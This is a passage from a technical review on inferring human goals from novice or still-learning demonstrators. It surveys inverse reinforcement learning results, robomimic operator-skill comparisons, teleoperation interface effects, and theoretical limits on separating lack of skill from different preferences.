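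A person's learning, which has so far been an obstacle for the robot, can also be a source of information, because the way people respond to an experience reveals whether they liked it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. An observer sees the actions and the fruit, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

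Suppose the outcomes are swapped half the time, so the choice of action makes no difference. Someone who knows this chooses at random, which reveals nothing about the fruit she likes. Someone who is still learning will tend to repeat an action that was followed by the fruit she likes and avoid one that wasn't. If she gets an apple and then repeats the action, she probably likes apples, even though she is wrong to think that the action caused the apple.

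When the actions are reliable, the person who already knows what she wants is more informative, because she picks the action for her favourite fruit from the beginning. The first choice of someone who is still learning gives no information about her taste.

Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in a simulated grid with two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4. Demonstrators who were still learning could reveal more than settled ones when both chose fairly randomly, with a β of 2, but settled demonstrators revealed more at a β of 10. In small, randomly generated tasks, each demonstration by someone who was learning carried less information, but a series of them carried more in total. A settled demonstrator keeps showing the same best behaviour, while one who is learning reacts to many different outcomes, including bad ones.

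An observer gains from this only if it treats the person as still learning. The grid had 25 possible combinations of rewards, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. If it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was not learning, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. One parameter in the simulations sets how far a person judges an action by everything that followed it rather than by its immediate result and her existing expectations. When the true value of this parameter was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20%.

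Wrongly assuming that demonstrators already knew what they wanted did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. The practice is sensible for a learner that assumes settled preferences, but it discards early reactions that a better model could use.

### Learning from improvement

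In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) use a demonstrator's improvement as evidence of the goal. They imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching his friend Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Neither Bob nor Alice knows the rules at first. If Bob assumes that Alice is getting better, he can work out what the game rewards from what she stops doing and what she does more often. He might then play better than she does.

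Their method treats her play as a series of policies. It assumes that she finds each new policy by working out how well every move would turn out under the old one, then applying the noisy-choice formula to those values. Taking the logarithm of the new probabilities and dividing by β therefore recovers the value of each move, up to a constant for each situation. That value includes later rewards, so the method adds a correction based on how much the two policies differ in the situations that come next. The resulting reward function has the same best policy as the true one, although its rewards for individual moves may differ.

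In principle, an observer can infer a learner's goal from two successive policies. Jacq and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a player who scored −19.7 by moving at random and 0.72 after one improvement to her policy. An observer that knew both policies exactly inferred a reward function from them, and the best policy for that reward function scored 5.68, the highest score possible. Matching the player's behaviour could not have achieved this, since she had not yet played well.

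A real observer can see a learner's moves but not the policies behind them. When Jacq and colleagues gave their observer 1,000 moves from each stage of learning, it outscored three of four kinds of simulated player. One of these three improved in random steps, which the method doesn't assume, and scored 1.76 against the observer's 3.95. The fourth player, which used a common reinforcement learning method called Q-learning, scored 3.99 against the observer's 3.65, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

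These results are encouraging, but a person doesn't stop learning for 1,000 moves at each level of skill. People also get tired, or pick up a bad habit and keep it, and an observer that assumes improvement would treat the bad habit as an improvement. Later methods make other demanding assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* describes a setting in which the observer sees the numbers that define the player's policy at every stage, but nobody can measure those numbers in a person.

 

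*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) does not need the access to policies that the gradient-based method of 2020 requires. Instead, it assumes that the player improves by a standard machine-learning rule, in small steps of a known size. This is reasonable when the player is a program, but a designer does not know the step size for a person.

### How much of a preference is there to find

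Even with a good model of how someone learns, her choices limit what an observer can recover. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that the less a player explores, the less accurately anyone can estimate the rewards from her choices. The error in the estimate for an arm shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of times she pulls it. If she learns efficiently, the number of times she pulls a poor arm grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of turns. Going from a thousand turns to a million doubles that logarithm, which lowers the limit on the error by only 29%.

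In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) reach a starker result for when the observer knows only that a player's average regret eventually vanishes. The observer can find the player's favourite option by predicting that she prefers whatever she chose last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how she values the other options. Someone who orders tea every day may like coffee almost as much or may hate it, so an observer who has seen only her orders can't tell whether she would want coffee if the café ran out of tea.

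An observer can learn more about her preferences if she keeps making the kind of mistakes that the noisy-choice model describes, because she will then choose coffee by mistake more often if she likes it almost as much as tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows her β can recover her full preferences from how often she chooses each option, as long as her own estimates approach the truth quickly enough.

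Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim only to recover what the demonstrator currently believes about the options. Their method works while she is still exploring but becomes unstable once she has nearly settled on one option, because the inferred values are then more sensitive to small errors in the estimated choice probabilities. Under the noisy-choice formula with a β of 1, changing the estimated probability of a choice from 50% to 51% changes the inferred difference in value by 0.04, but changing it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

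Knowing a demonstrator's beliefs is useful for predicting what she will do next, but it isn't enough for helping her. After she drinks a stale cup of tea, an observer could correctly infer that she thinks tea is worthless, but a robot that acted on this would never give her a fresh cup.

### Whether people learn like the simulated players

Chan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators in their experiments, as did Giles and Chan, who left experiments with real people to future work. Petriconi and colleagues also used simulated data, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only theory. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) adds a risk-averse human and lets the robot observe how much each arm's rewards vary, but describes this as a step towards more complex models of people.

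The simulations do include one strategy that researchers have used to describe how people play bandits, the upper credible limit. Wrongly assuming that this player was fully informed gave the worst inferences of all, with a score of −0.30. The robot trained on that assumption still raised her reward by 1.28, about half as much as the robot trained for her. She chooses so noisily that a robot can help just by making her choices steadier, even if its model of why they vary is wrong. If real newcomers resemble her, ignoring their learning may do less harm than the tea-and-coffee example suggests, but if they are closer to the epsilon-greedy player, the same robot would leave them much worse off than having no robot.

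## Measured differences between novice and expert demonstrations

The players in section 5 were programs, as were many of the demonstrators in section 4. Other researchers have recorded people of differing skill steering a robot through the same task, then trained a learner on the recordings. Their learners copy actions without inferring the demonstrator's goal, so the results show which of a novice's faults end up in the robot's behaviour. They are only indirect evidence of how those faults would distort an inferred goal.

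### Robomimic's six operators

Much of this work uses robomimic, a set of demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Six people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control, and each gave 50 demonstrations of each task, for 300 per task. In the Can task, the arm moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it places a square nut on a rod. Robomimic labels two of the operators "better" (experienced), two "okay" (adequate) and two "worse" (inexperienced). Each label applies to all of an operator's demonstrations, so a clumsy attempt by an experienced operator still counts as "better".

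Mandlekar and colleagues trained a network with a short memory to copy 90 demonstrations from one group at a time. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the published success rates beside those from its own reruns, which were close. On the Square task, the network that copied the better operators succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for the one that copied the worse operators. On the Can task, the figures were 99% and 92%.

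Mandlekar and colleagues also found that adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' made the robot succeed more often. A designer could keep every recording because of this result, or record only experts because of the success rates. The right choice depends on why the worse operators' demonstrations are worse.

### Where the extra time goes

Guo and colleagues compared the two better operators with the two worse ones and left out the middle pair. On Square, a worse operator's demonstration lasted 1.93 times as long as a better operator's on average. To test whether hesitation explained the difference, they removed every moment when the gripper was moving slower than two centimetres a second from both groups' recordings, but the ratio fell only to 1.81.

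The worse operators were slow while moving, so fumbled grasps don't explain the gap either. In demonstrations that needed just one grasp, they still took 1.74 times as long as the better operators to get from gripping the nut to placing it. The robots learned this slowness. In attempts with a single grasp, those trained on the worse operators took 1.95 times as long over the same stretch as those trained on the better ones.

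Robomimic's test stops at 25 seconds and counts any later success as a failure. (Of the worse operators' own 100 demonstrations of Square, 13 run past that limit.) Guo and colleagues let each robot carry on for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded. With 100 demonstrations of Square, they found:

| The robot copied | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
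| The better operators | 55% | 57% |
| The worse operators | 35% | 52% |

With the longer time limit, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so most of the extra failures were robots running out of time. Whether slowness is a fault depends on the user. A robot that needs 40 seconds to place a nut may be useless on an assembly line but fine in a home workshop. Even with the longer limit, the robots that copied the worse operators had 26% fewer successes in the same running time.

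Slowness explains much less of the gap on the Can task, where about three quarters of it remained at 100 seconds. The main fault therefore differs between two fairly similar tasks, even with the same kinds of operator and the same learning method.

### What a novice's demonstration is worth

To express the gap in demonstrations, Guo and colleagues trained robots on sets of up to 100 demonstrations and estimated how many each group needed to reach the same success rate. The table shows how many demonstrations from the worse operators do the work of one from the better operators:

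| Task | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Can | 1.88 | 1.61 |

Under the shorter limit on Square, 62 demonstrations from the worse operators are worth about 40 from the better ones, averaged over the set sizes tested. Robots that copied the worse operators gained less from extra demonstrations. If this ratio followed that trend, it would rise by 31% between a set of 12 and a set of 100. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 5% to 68%), but it suggests the gap may be wider in large sets.

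The worse operators' demonstrations also take longer to record. The worse operators need about three times as many hours of recording (1.55 × 1.93) to match a set from the better operators. For a new Square set, hiring the worse operators would save money only if their hourly pay was less than a third of the better operators'. With the 100-second limit, the threshold is a little under half.

All these figures come from four people. Guo and colleagues' intervals show how much the results vary when they retrain the robot on the same people's recordings. Two other novices might have a quite different exchange rate.

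### Mixed operators are harder to copy

Large collections nearly always mix operators, and a mixture turns out to be worth less than the sum of its parts. If each demonstration kept the value it has among others from its own group, the value of a mixed set would follow from simple addition:

value of a mixed set = better demonstrations + (worse demonstrations / 1.55)

By this formula, 50 demonstrations from each group would be worth about 82 from the better operators. Guo and colleagues found that a half-and-half set on Square needs 13% more demonstrations than addition predicts. The excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. Applying it to their averages gives these approximate values for 100 demonstrations:

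| 100 demonstrations of Square | Value at 25 seconds | Value at 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All from the worse operators | 65 | 90 |
| Half from each group, by addition | 82 | 95 |
| Half from each group, as measured | 73 | 84 |

At 100 seconds, the mixed set is worth less than a set of only the worse operators' demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, robots trained on the mixed set also succeeded less often (47% of the time) than robots trained only on the worse operators' demonstrations (52%).

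One possible reason is that the standard training procedure uses each demonstration in proportion to its length, so slow operators who supply half the demonstrations account for two thirds of the training material. Guo and colleagues retrained the robots with every demonstration weighted equally, and the excess was still 14%.

The difference in pace is a more plausible explanation. Suppose two people have just gripped the nut in the same place, and in the next half second one moves it four centimetres and the other moves it two. A learner trained to copy both has two different movements for the same situation and no information about which person to imitate. Guo and colleagues take this explanation from *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, a 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues, and consider their own result consistent with it, but they don't test it directly.

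Mixing demonstrations from different experts can cause the same trouble. In sets of 40 demonstrations of Square, robots that copied one operator labelled "better" had about 1.8 times the odds of success of robots that copied two operators with that label. Each operator was easier to learn from alone. Guo and colleagues also cite work by Luo and colleagues in which greater variety in movement shape often raised success up to a point and then lowered it. Agreement among demonstrators can matter as much as their skill when a robot learns by copying.

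The demonstrations that worse operators have already recorded are still worth keeping. When Guo and colleagues added these to an equal number from better operators, success rose at every size they tested. Adding 40 from the worse operators to 40 from the better ones helped about as much as 18 more from the better operators would have. The mixture does badly only when compared with a set of the same size from one group. The two findings from 2021 are therefore compatible, because a novice's demonstration can be a useful addition even though it is a poor substitute for an expert's.

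### Beginners outside the usual group

Robomimic's worse operators may be quite good compared with the people who would teach a robot at home. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) also used Layman2 in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*. In this dataset, 15 people without expertise together gave 300 demonstrations of Can and 300 of Square. These demonstrations are longer, vary more in their paths and contain more trial and error.

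The learner was a diffusion policy, which copies by starting from random numbers and refining them into a series of movements. Sojib and colleagues trained it on each whole set and on half of each set, chosen either by the quality labels or by a score they had devised. These are the success rates when the robot knew the positions of the objects:

| Demonstrations | All | Half, chosen by label | Half, chosen by score |
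|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, Can | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Robomimic, Square | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Layman2, Can | 31% | 71% | 86% |
| Layman2, Square | 44% | 73% | 79% |

When the robot worked from camera images, training on the whole Layman2 set gave success rates of 5% on Can and 21% on Square, compared with 97% and 87% for robomimic.

Finishing late can't explain these gaps as it did in the earlier Square results. Sojib and colleagues set each time limit by the longest demonstrations in the set, so robots trained on lay users' demonstrations had 2.4 times as long for Can and 1.75 times as long for Square, yet they still failed far more often. Guo and colleagues found that adding the worse operators' recordings helped, but here removing the worst half of the recordings more than doubled the success rate on Can when the researchers chose what to keep by label or by their own score. Another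 ranking method lowered the rate from 31% to 21%, so the benefit depends on discarding the right half.

It is less clear what was wrong with the discarded half. Sojib and colleagues present their score as a measure of jerky, oscillating movement. It breaks the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast components, as one might break a sound into low and high notes, and adds up the power of all of them. But a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, fixes that total:

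total power = number of moments × sum of (position)² over all moments

The total doesn't depend on how the power is divided between slow and fast components. As defined in the paper, then, a jerky demonstration scores about the same as a smooth one of equal length in the same part of the workspace, while one that takes twice as long scores about four times as high. The experiment is good evidence that discarding the longest novice demonstrations helps. It is much weaker evidence that jerkiness was the problem. (Section 8 takes up methods that filter demonstrations or estimate a person's skill.)

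Sojib and colleagues also had five older adults at a retirement facility teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. Each participant had 30 minutes to try two kinds of controller, then gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, stopping when tired or uncomfortable. The researchers used each person's demonstrations to adapt a separate copy of π0.5, a general-purpose robot model already trained on many other tasks.

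Over 20 attempts each, the five robots succeeded between 0% and 35% of the time, with an average of 15%. After the researchers discarded the 40% of demonstrations with the highest scores, the average rose to 38% and all five robots did better, though one participant's robot went only from two successes to three. No robot learned the same task from an expert, so the study doesn't show how much of the failure came from the participants' lack of skill and how much from a hard task or a small number of demonstrations.

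### How much of the difference is in the controls

An operator's skill at a task depends on the controls provided, so comparing operators also measures the controls. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on the most experience with this issue, with more than 200,000 hours of recording across more than 20,000 tasks, but most of its figures come from much smaller experiments.

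The team's logs show that novices tend to move one part of the robot's body at a time, while experienced operators more often overlap the movements. This difference in strategy would make a novice slow even if each movement were quick. The difference also shrinks with practice. Six operators who worked continuously for five to seven weeks started at about 180 to 400 successfully handled items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030. This comparison follows the same people over time, unlike the one between robomimic's operators, so greater initial ability can't explain the improvement.

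But changing the controls can have a similar effect within a day. The Maniformer team timed two tasks with three control arrangements, 30 times each. In one, the operator steered everything with hand controllers and had to switch between body parts. In another, a headset steered the base and head, and software worked out how the waist should move. The median time to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 16.7. The median time to wipe two parts of a table fell from 27.0 seconds to 15.3.

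The slower arrangement took 2.1 times as long on one task and 1.8 times as long on the other, about the same ratio as between robomimic's worse and better operators. The tasks and robots differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, a designer who sees slow, one-thing-at-a-time demonstrations can't assume the operator is the cause.

Delay produces other features typical of novice demonstrations. In a simulation where operators had to bring the robot's hand to a two-centimetre target, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the average time from 13 to 26 seconds, and at 800 milliseconds the average was 62 seconds. The delay made operators overshoot, wait to see what had happened and then come back. A learner would see the same detour if the operator had misjudged the distance.

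Even experienced operators look less skilled when the controls are unsuitable. One experienced operator opened a door in all 30 attempts when the arm yielded to contact, but in only 25 of 30 when it stiffly followed the commanded path. In the notation of section 4, the stiff arm removed some good outcomes from an expert's choice set.

The Maniformer team reports that robots copying these faults kept about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with detours but only 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly the motion changes. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. This fits the distinction in section 4 between random slips and systematic errors, because shaking resembles a random slip while a detour gives the learner a consistent path to follow.

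### What an efficient demonstration leaves out

In another of the Maniformer team's experiments, the most direct demonstrations were the least useful. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with whichever hand was nearer. Some operators could see the block themselves, so they reached straight for it with the correct hand. Others controlled the robot through its own cameras but had been told where the block was. In a third set of demonstrations, the robot first leaned over to look.

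| Demonstrations | Robot chose the correct hand | Robot moved the block successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Operator saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Operator knew where it was | 53% | 40% |
| Operator looked through the robot's cameras first | 100% | 60% |

The robots that copied the direct demonstrations did no better than chance because nothing in their images explained the operator's choice, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

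This comparison varied the demonstrators' instructions, not their skill. But skilled people are likely to skip looking around for the same reason, since they already know from practice where things are. A newcomer who has to search for the block would record the searching that the robot needs to learn from. The coffee-making example in section 2 shows a form of the same problem.

Experts may also leave out mistakes, and so give no examples of how to recover from them. The drifting car in section 1 lacked such examples. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured the value of recoveries by comparing two ways of adding to a robot's training. One was to give it 100 more complete demonstrations. The other was to let it attempt the task 100 times with a person ready to take over whenever it was about to fail, then train it on the stretches the person controlled.

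Across eight tasks, the robots began with an average success rate of about 26%. The extra demonstrations raised this to 58%, and the corrections to 94%. On a simulated task that involved opening a fridge and picking up a radio, 100 more demonstrations actually left the robot slightly worse, at 30% instead of 40%, while corrections brought it to 90%. (In the two simulated tasks, a program carried out both the demonstrations and the corrections, and a person only decided when to step in.)

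This supports the idea that a novice's recoveries could teach a robot something that flawless demonstrations don't, but it doesn't show that novices' demonstrations do so in practice. A person who drops the nut and picks it up again has also recorded the drop, and a robot that copies everything will learn both. Ai and colleagues tested a robot that also learned from its own actions, including those that led up to a mistake. On the fridge task this made little difference, with a success rate of 88% after four rounds. On a task with strawberries, the success rate was 11%, compared with 93% when the robot learned only from the original demonstrations and the corrections.

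The system could separate recoveries from mistakes because a sensor in the grip recorded when the person took over. A novice's ordinary demonstration is a single recording with no such signal to separate the good part from the bad.

### Three people correcting the same kind of robot

Ai and colleagues also checked whether correction works for people of differing experience. Three operators supervised a robot arm that was learning to hang a mug on a rack. Each completed three rounds of 25 attempts, 225 in all, and the diffusion policy was retrained after each round. The measure was the share of the time that the operator was in control, counted from the beginning of the study:

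| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

The figures are cumulative, so they understate how much operator B changed. B intervened twice as much as the others at first. If attempts were about equally long throughout, B was in control for roughly 13% of the time in the last two rounds, compared with 10% for A and 14% for C.

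B's high share doesn't establish that B was the novice. A beginner might have a high share because they take longer to correct each mistake, but so might a careful expert who takes over at the first sign of trouble. The share also falls when an operator becomes more willing to let the robot keep struggling. It measures how much work the operator did, not how often the resulting robot would succeed alone. The study had only one person at each level of experience, so it shows that correction can become less work for different people but provides little evidence about whose corrections are better.

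### Artificial noise is not a novice

Recruiting novices is slow, so researchers often make poor demonstrations by adding random errors to good ones. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *AWLS* to test a method that favours the better actions in a set of mixed quality. Their experts were programs that used a robot hand to perform four simulated tasks, such as opening a laptop. The researchers added noise to the expert's action at every step. The noise drifted from moment to moment but averaged out to zero, and they increased it until the expert succeeded less than 20% of the time.

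Tang and colleagues warn that adding noise to an expert's actions is an imperfect substitute for demonstrations by real people. Real operators hesitate, grasp again, take indirect paths and pause, all while pursuing the goal. The added noise reproduces sloppy execution but not a poor strategy.

The measurements in this section support the warning. Robomimic's worse operators usually finish the task but take longer, whereas the experts with added noise usually fail. Novices who move one body part at a time are using a different strategy from experts, which no amount of added noise will reproduce. If the figures for jerk and detours hold more generally, a robot that copies demonstrations may also partly smooth out the errors that noise imitates best.

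Several of the paper's claims depend on this noise. One is that the method holds up better than its rivals as the share of poor demonstrations grows. Another is that it can tell good actions from bad ones, since it gave undisturbed actions 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of disturbed ones. This result shows that the method can detect added noise, which is probably easier than recognising an unnecessary detour.

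The tests on real robots don't have this weakness. People gave 70 demonstrations of each of five tasks, with natural variation in speed, pauses and corrections. The method succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for plain copying. Its lead over two other methods, which scored 50 and 51, was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues did not compare operators by skill, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help a novice more than an expert.

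The low scores of the noisy humans in section 3's cooking game rest on artificial noise too.

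## Whether lack of skill can be told apart from a different goal

Robomimic's operators all had the same task, so researchers could attribute a slow or clumsy demonstration to lack of skill. A learner in the nursery of section 1 can't be as sure, because a different goal can lead to the same demonstrations as a lack of skill. Suppose the arm can drop unhealthy plants into a near bin or a far one, and the temporary worker drops them all into the near bin. He may want them there, or he may want them in the far bin, like everyone else, but be unable to swing the arm that far.

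### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot show whether a demonstrator lacks skill or has a different goal. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, neither of which can be observed. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes the demonstrator's skill, habits and mistakes. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

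Three extreme explanations fit the worker equally well:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What a robot should do for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | The near bin | Takes the best option | Use the near bin |
| Fully anti-rational | The far bin | Takes the worst option | Use the far bin |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Uses the near bin whatever he wants | Use either |

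Each of them gives the near bin a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Even after a thousand plants, the learner has gained no information about his goal.

The anti-rational explanation is far-fetched, but the indifferent planner plausibly describes a novice who can only reach the near bin. He would use that bin even if he wanted the far one, so his choice doesn't show which he wants.

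Suppose the right bin is worth 1 to him and the wrong bin −1. A robot that always uses the near bin risks a regret of 2 per plant. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 per plant, whichever bin he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a robot in this position does, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the largest possible regret.

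Watching the demonstrator in other situations can make some explanations more plausible than others. If the designer swaps the bins and he still uses the near one, his reach becomes a more plausible explanation than a preference for one bin. But no such test can rule out the anti-rational explanation, which reverses both his goal and his way of choosing, so it predicts the same actions. The theorem already assumes that the learner knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't solve the problem either, because his answer is another action, and the learner has to assume that he answers truthfully.

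### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argued as follows:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
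2. Each of the three extreme explanations takes only a few more instructions than that description. The rational one, for example, gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
3. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

Under the rational explanation, a worker who drops a plant wanted to drop it. A sensible account would have to include how far he can reach, how often he slips and what he misunderstands about the arm, so it is probably longer than the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and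 people disagree about that with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

Any sensible explanation of a demonstrator's behaviour has an opposite of similar length, in which the reward function and the planner are both reversed. Even a small difference in length matters, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity might therefore favour one of the two quite strongly. But which one it favours can depend on the programming language used to write them, which has nothing to do with the demonstrator.

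### What a learner can assume instead

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions that might help a machine tell goals from mistakes. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the other is that the learner knows the demonstrator's goal on some tasks. Either way, the learner must also assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks.

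The demonstrators were programs moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and five had systematic faults, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the chance of an accident. Six more were versions of these with random slips. The learner used a neural network as its planner, and Shah and colleagues scored it on how much of the available reward it could earn by acting on the goal it inferred. Averaging their results within each group of six gives:

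| How the learner explained the behaviour | Demonstrators without random slips | Demonstrators with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed the best choices | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed noisy choices | 75% | 85% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner and goals together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner and goals together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |

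The last row illustrates the impossibility result. With optimal demonstrators, the learner without a near-optimal start predicted moves in new grids better than the learner with one (72% to 64%), but the goals the first learner inferred were nearly worthless.

When demonstrators made no random slips, assuming that they chose optimally did just as well as learning the planner, although five of the six had a systematic fault. The advantage of a learned planner was that it worked for demonstrators both with and without slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy from using a neural network outweighed the benefit. Their conclusion fits only the half of their demonstrators who made no slips, because an exact planning calculation with a fixed demonstrator model earned 96% in that group but only 48% in the other.

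Assuming competence is least safe with novices. It rules out a worker who always does the opposite of what he wants, but it can also lead the learner to rule out one who can't reach the far bin. Giving him a task with a known goal is more useful here. If the grower asks him to put ten plants in the far bin and none gets there, his earlier use of the near bin is weak evidence of what he wants. If all ten do, he probably chose the near bin on purpose. Reddy and colleagues similarly used landings with known goals to estimate their players' false beliefs. The test fails if the worker tries harder than usual because someone is watching.

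### How much a slightly wrong model matters

A designer's model of the demonstrator will be somewhat wrong even if it starts from a sensible assumption, and a single false detail can change the inferred goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

As the drinks example in section 3 showed, checking the model's predictions may not expose the mistake. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal but gets two days wrong is 98% accurate, so a designer who chose the more accurate model would choose the one with the wrong goal.

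Hong and colleagues asked how large the error in the inferred reward can be when the learner's model of the person is nearly right. Their worst case relies on the contrived behaviour mentioned in Section 4. In their illustration, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1, and a goal near 0 means that low settings suit her better. She behaves as the learner's noisy-choice model predicts, except that when her goal is very close to 0, she greatly overvalues a narrow range of settings around 1. The range can be so narrow that she rarely chooses a setting in it, which keeps the average mismatch between the model and her behaviour tiny. But if the only demonstration is a setting of 1, the learner infers a goal near 1 when hers is near 0.

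The quirk has to coincide exactly with the demonstration, and the proof requires a continuous range of actions. Few novices probably behave like this.

Under the regularity condition in section 4, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the mismatch. This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Because the error is squared, halving the mismatch lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%. The constant c can also be very small. For a choice between two options under the noisy-choice formula, c is the smallest value of

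β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of choosing the preferred option. If the person may value one option up to 2 more than the other, 2/c is 19 when β is 1 and about 1,760 when β is 5. Someone with a β of 5 takes her favourite nearly every time whether she likes it a little or a lot, so a slight error in the model can greatly change the inferred strength of her preference.

Hong and colleagues also limit the mismatch that a false belief about the environment can cause:

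mismatch ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × size of the false belief

Here γ is the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. The grid had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. If a person believes that accidents happen 29% of the time when the true rate is 30%, the size of the false belief is 0.02, and the formula allows a mismatch of 1,500. The learner already knew that the reward lay between 1 and 4, so a bound this large guarantees nothing useful about it.

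The regularity condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A person who plans well on this grid will break the condition even without any quirks.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. They simulated demonstrators with false beliefs about the environment, demonstrators who undervalued the future, and half-trained ones who were still learning to land a spacecraft. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the mismatch. The test with a copy of real players showed the same pattern. But in each experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of a goal square or the position of a landing pad. With so little to infer, a learner has few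 ways to mistake a lack of skill for a preference. In the main test with the copy, each step also moved the demonstrator model straight towards the copy. A designer guessing at a novice's faults can't count on improving the model so directly.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors are harmless, assuming unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward function had the same best behaviour as the true one or, under a stricter standard, ranked all possible behaviours in the same order.

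| The learner's demonstrator model | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The noisy-choice model is therefore much safer than assuming perfection. If a novice errs at random but still makes the right choice at each move more often than any particular wrong one, her mistakes will not lead the learner to the wrong goal in the long run, even if it assumes the wrong β for her.

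The condition excludes many of the novices in section 4. The joystick user never holds the cup upright, so the best outcome is not her most frequent one. The condition can also exclude a novice who knows her limits. Suppose she carries the cup by a long route because she would probably spill it on the short, awkward one. This is sensible, but the theorem defines the best action as the one that is best for someone who will make no mistakes later, so the learner concludes that she likes the long route.

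Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly all such models lose the guarantee if the learner is wrong about how the environment responds to actions, or about how much the person discounts the future. Even when the demonstrator model is right, the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new environment that responds differently. This is a problem because a common reason to infer a goal instead of copying actions is to cope when conditions change. However, these results are about whether the inferred goal leads to exactly the same best behaviour as the true goal, and Skalse and Abate accept that a nearly correct description of the environment will presumably give nearly the right behaviour.

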